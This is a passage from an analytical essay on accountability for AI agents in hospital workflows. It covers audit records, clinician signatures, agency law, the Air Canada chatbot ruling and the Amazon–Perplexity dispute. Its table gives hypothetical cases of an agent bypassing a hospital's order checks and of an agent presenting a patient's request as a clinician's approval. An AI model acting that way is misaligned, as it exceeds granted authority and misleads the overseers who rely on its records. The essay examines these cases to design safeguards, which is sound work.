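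The draft does not explain how to record several AI systems working in sequence. The German developers handle this by saving the transcript separately with its own Provenance record, and a hospital could do the same for each sub-agent. The guide is meant to show where AI took part, so the hospital would have to add the grant and the rule that allowed the action.

Who writes the entry also affects its value. If the agent writes "approved by clinician 204", the log contains only the agent's claim that she approved, which may be wrong. The authorization server should record her approval, and the enforcement point should record the rule it applied. Access to these logs needs its own limits, because a stored prompt may contain the treatment notes that the patient refused to share.

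### What a clinician's signature adds

When a clinician signs an agent's draft, she adopts it as her own clinical judgement. Until then, the record contains only the agent's statement. Her signature is useful as evidence only if it covers the exact text, so that any later edit invalidates it.

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. Both groups expected to remain responsible for the outcomes of tasks they handed to an agent. One physician said, "I can't really say, 'The AI did it, not me.'" Nurses spoke more about having to notice an error and step in, and one pointed out that patients would bring their complaints to the staff. The participants were volunteers who mostly described what they expected from future agents, so the interviews do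 not establish how hospitals assign blame.

Keeping a person responsible for a decision is of little use if the person cannot exercise that responsibility. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 reports. Professionals kept the authority to decide in the patient-facing clinical workflows. But only 13 reports described systems that met all the reviewers' criteria for agentic behaviour, and two of those tested nurses working with a live system. The reviewers found no study of accountability or redress after an AI error. They also caution that having a nurse at the end of a workflow does not show that the nurse's review was informed, timely or independent.

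If a clinician signs forty drafts in two minutes, she has three seconds for each, so her signatures are genuine but poor evidence that she checked the doses. The hospital should keep each draft as she saw it, the sources available to her, the changes she made and how long she had it open. One nurse told Mache and colleagues that "people stop questioning the system because it usually works", so a long run of unchanged drafts could mean that the agent is accurate or that nobody is reading them. The hospital can find out which by having a second clinician check a sample.

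Staff who must catch the agent's errors also need permission to act on them. If a nurse is expected to notice a dangerous dose, she should be able to put the order on hold without first finding the clinician whose authority the agent used.

### Actual and apparent authority in law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of agency law that American courts often consult, defines an agent as a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. A company can be an agent, but software cannot, because it cannot legally hold rights or owe duties. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when the program malfunctions in a way nobody expected.

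The law of agency therefore applies directly to the people and companies around the follow-up agent, but only by analogy to the software. Treating the agent as an instrument is simple if one person uses it, but who "used" it is much less clear when the patient typed a request, the software drew on the clinician's authority and the hospital had installed the system.

A human agent has *actual authority* to take an action if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to her, that the principal wants her to take it. Someone has *apparent authority* if an outsider reasonably believes that they may act for the principal, and the principal's own words or conduct caused that belief.

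For example, a hospital might tell a laboratory that its scheduler orders tests, but privately limit her to orders below $500. If she orders $2,000 of tests, she acts without actual authority, but the laboratory knew nothing of the limit and can probably hold the hospital to the order. If the hospital's software placed the same order, a court could reach a similar result by treating the order as the hospital's own act. A limit inside the software's credential may therefore give the hospital little protection against an outsider who could not see it.

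In law, a person cannot create apparent authority merely by claiming to have it, and the same rule applies in the logic. If an app identifies itself to the hospital as the patient's representative, the hospital needs evidence that traces back to her, such as her approval through the portal.

The law also allows *ratification*, in which a principal adopts an act already done on her behalf, generally with knowledge of the material facts. A clinician who learns the next morning of an unauthorized dose change and knowingly approves it may take on its legal consequences, but her approval would not excuse a breach of the prescribing rules. The record should show that she approved the change afterwards, because the logic would have supported it only if she had approved it first.

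### Two principals with opposed interests

A human agent owes her principal loyalty, and may not act for the opposing side in the same matter unless the principal consents. Under the Restatement, an agent who acts for both sides of a transaction must tell each side that she also acts for the other, disclose the facts that would reasonably affect their judgement, and deal fairly with both. A principal's consent is effective only if the agent obtained it in good faith and with that disclosure. It must cover a specific act, or a type of act the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

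The patient and the hospital usually want the same thing from the follow-up agent, but in requests 5 and 6 they oppose each other. A human representing both could not present the hospital's reasons for refusing the app while the patient believed the representative was working only for her. A line in the portal's terms of use about "possible conflicts" would be weak evidence of consent, because it would not explain what the agent will do in a dispute.

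Full disclosure is sometimes impossible. If the clinician asks why the agent has suggested a different drug, the answer may depend on the treatment notes that the patient has refused to share. A human representative who learns something in confidence from one client that another client needs to know may have to withdraw, and an agent can do the equivalent by passing the matter to a person. In request 6, the hospital could refer the patient to a patient advocate and stop its agent from arguing for either side.

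These duties are a good standard for the design because they address the same risk, that a representative will serve one party at another's expense. They do not bind the software, however, and a hospital does not become the patient's legal agent merely by offering her an assistant.

Under the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only if authorized to do so, and remains responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If the hospital's supplier acts as the hospital's agent and hires another company to contact patients, the supplier is responsible to the hospital for that company's mistakes. If the hospital chooses and hires the second company itself, the supplier generally isn't responsible for them. Narrowing a token's permissions limits what the second company's software can do, but does not determine who is liable when the software does something wrong within those limits.

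### Where the answers differ

The logic, the records and agency law would give these answers in four situations.

| Situation | What the logic supports | What a good record shows | Likely position in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician approves a dose and the agent enters it | The clinician's authority | Her approval of that dose | The clinician made the order |
| The patient asks for a lower dose, and the agent submits it as the clinician's request under a standing delegation | The clinician's authority | The patient asked and the clinician approved nothing | The clinician did not authorize it, and the hospital may answer for its system |
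| The agent emails a laboratory an order above the hospital's limit, bypassing the checks | Nobody's authority | An order with no matching grant | The hospital may have to honour the order |
| The agent sends a restricted summary because the policy omits the patient's restriction | The hospital's authority | The hospital's rule and the patient's refusal | The hospital made the disclosure, unlawfully |

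The second situation is the most dangerous because the software has a complete proof and gives no warning. The error is visible only in the record of who asked. A hospital therefore should not rely on a valid token or a correct proof alone to defend an action.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to disclaim responsibility for its website chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the website, the reduction was not available after travel, and the airline refused his claim.

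Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had failed to take reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

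The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, so it did not have to decide whether the chatbot had actual or apparent authority. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Its reasoning would still fit a case where a hospital's agent wrongly promises a patient that her insurer will not learn about a visit. If she relies on that promise in deciding how to pay for her follow-up, the hospital would struggle to blame the agent.

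### When a platform refuses a user's agent

Sometimes a service refuses to deal with software that a user has permitted to act for her. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had given Power Ventures their Facebook credentials so that it could access their accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access. According to the legal-news site Mondaq, the court found that the company violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, by continuing to access Facebook without authorization after Facebook demanded in writing that it stop.

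Amazon relied on that case when it sued Perplexity, an AI company, in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and violated Amazon's terms of service, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On March 9, 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that it lacked Amazon's authorization regardless of what Amazon's users had permitted. The order also required Perplexity to destroy the data its agents had obtained, but the Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

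On August 4, the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. The judges treated the assistant as a tool, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. On this reading, the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same reason.

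Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests Amazon's pages from there. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not, by itself, entry to Amazon's computers. The ruling gives much less support to the many health apps whose own servers call the hospital's servers directly.

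The decision also came early in the case. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the question as new and the holding as limited to the facts presented. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the district court, and the judges noted that little earlier case law addresses responsibility for AI agents. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the decision in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

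Amazon can still enforce its terms of service as a contract. Abadi and colleagues' logic shows why a service might want to distinguish a user from software acting for her. In one of their examples, a file server accepts a user's requests but refuses those that come through a workstation known to be malicious. The server can do this only if the request identifies both the user and the workstation. If an agent impersonates its user, the service can't tell the two apart, so Amazon's complaint about identification has merit even if the hacking law offers no remedy.

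### The case for delegation rights

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should control this kind of access. They define a *delegation right* as an account holder's authority to let software use her existing privileges on her behalf. She must be able to revoke it, and the software must act as her representative without exceeding her permissions. The right concerns only how she uses her account, so it does not entitle an app to data or functions she could not reach herself.

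Supporters of such rights argue that a company should need a good reason to stop a person from using software to do what she may do by hand. A company can also block agents for commercial reasons. Perplexity accused Amazon of suppressing a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising, according to Jones Day. Two civil-liberties organizations, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union, urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, the institute wrote in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. The judges agreed that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

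Platforms respond that one user's permission does not cover the harm her agent may do to others. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that automated use can overload a service, weaken its fraud detection and expose other people's data. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" in its request for a rehearing.

Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements in an economic model. If the platform has full control, it can wait until users and developers have invested in an agent, then block it or demand payment. Users and developers expect this, so they invest too little. If the user has full control, the developer does not bear all the harm its agent causes, so it spends too little on safety. Under *certified delegation*, the platform must admit an agent that meets set requirements, such as proof of the user's authorization,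 an audit trail and limits on how often it calls the service. The platform may refuse an agent that does not meet them.

Zhang and Xu's simulations favour certification, but they use numbers chosen to illustrate the model, not estimated from a real dispute. The model also allows stricter control where identity, privacy or harm to third parties matters most. A hospital portal is one such case, since one careless agent could fill the clinic's calendar and take appointments that other patients need.

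Certification would suit a hospital well if someone independent handled it. The hospital or its software supplier may have its own assistant to protect, so neither should be able to reject a competitor without giving a reason that an outsider can check. The cost of certification could exclude small developers, including those who build tools for patients with rare diseases. Simpler requirements for agents that only read would reduce that cost.
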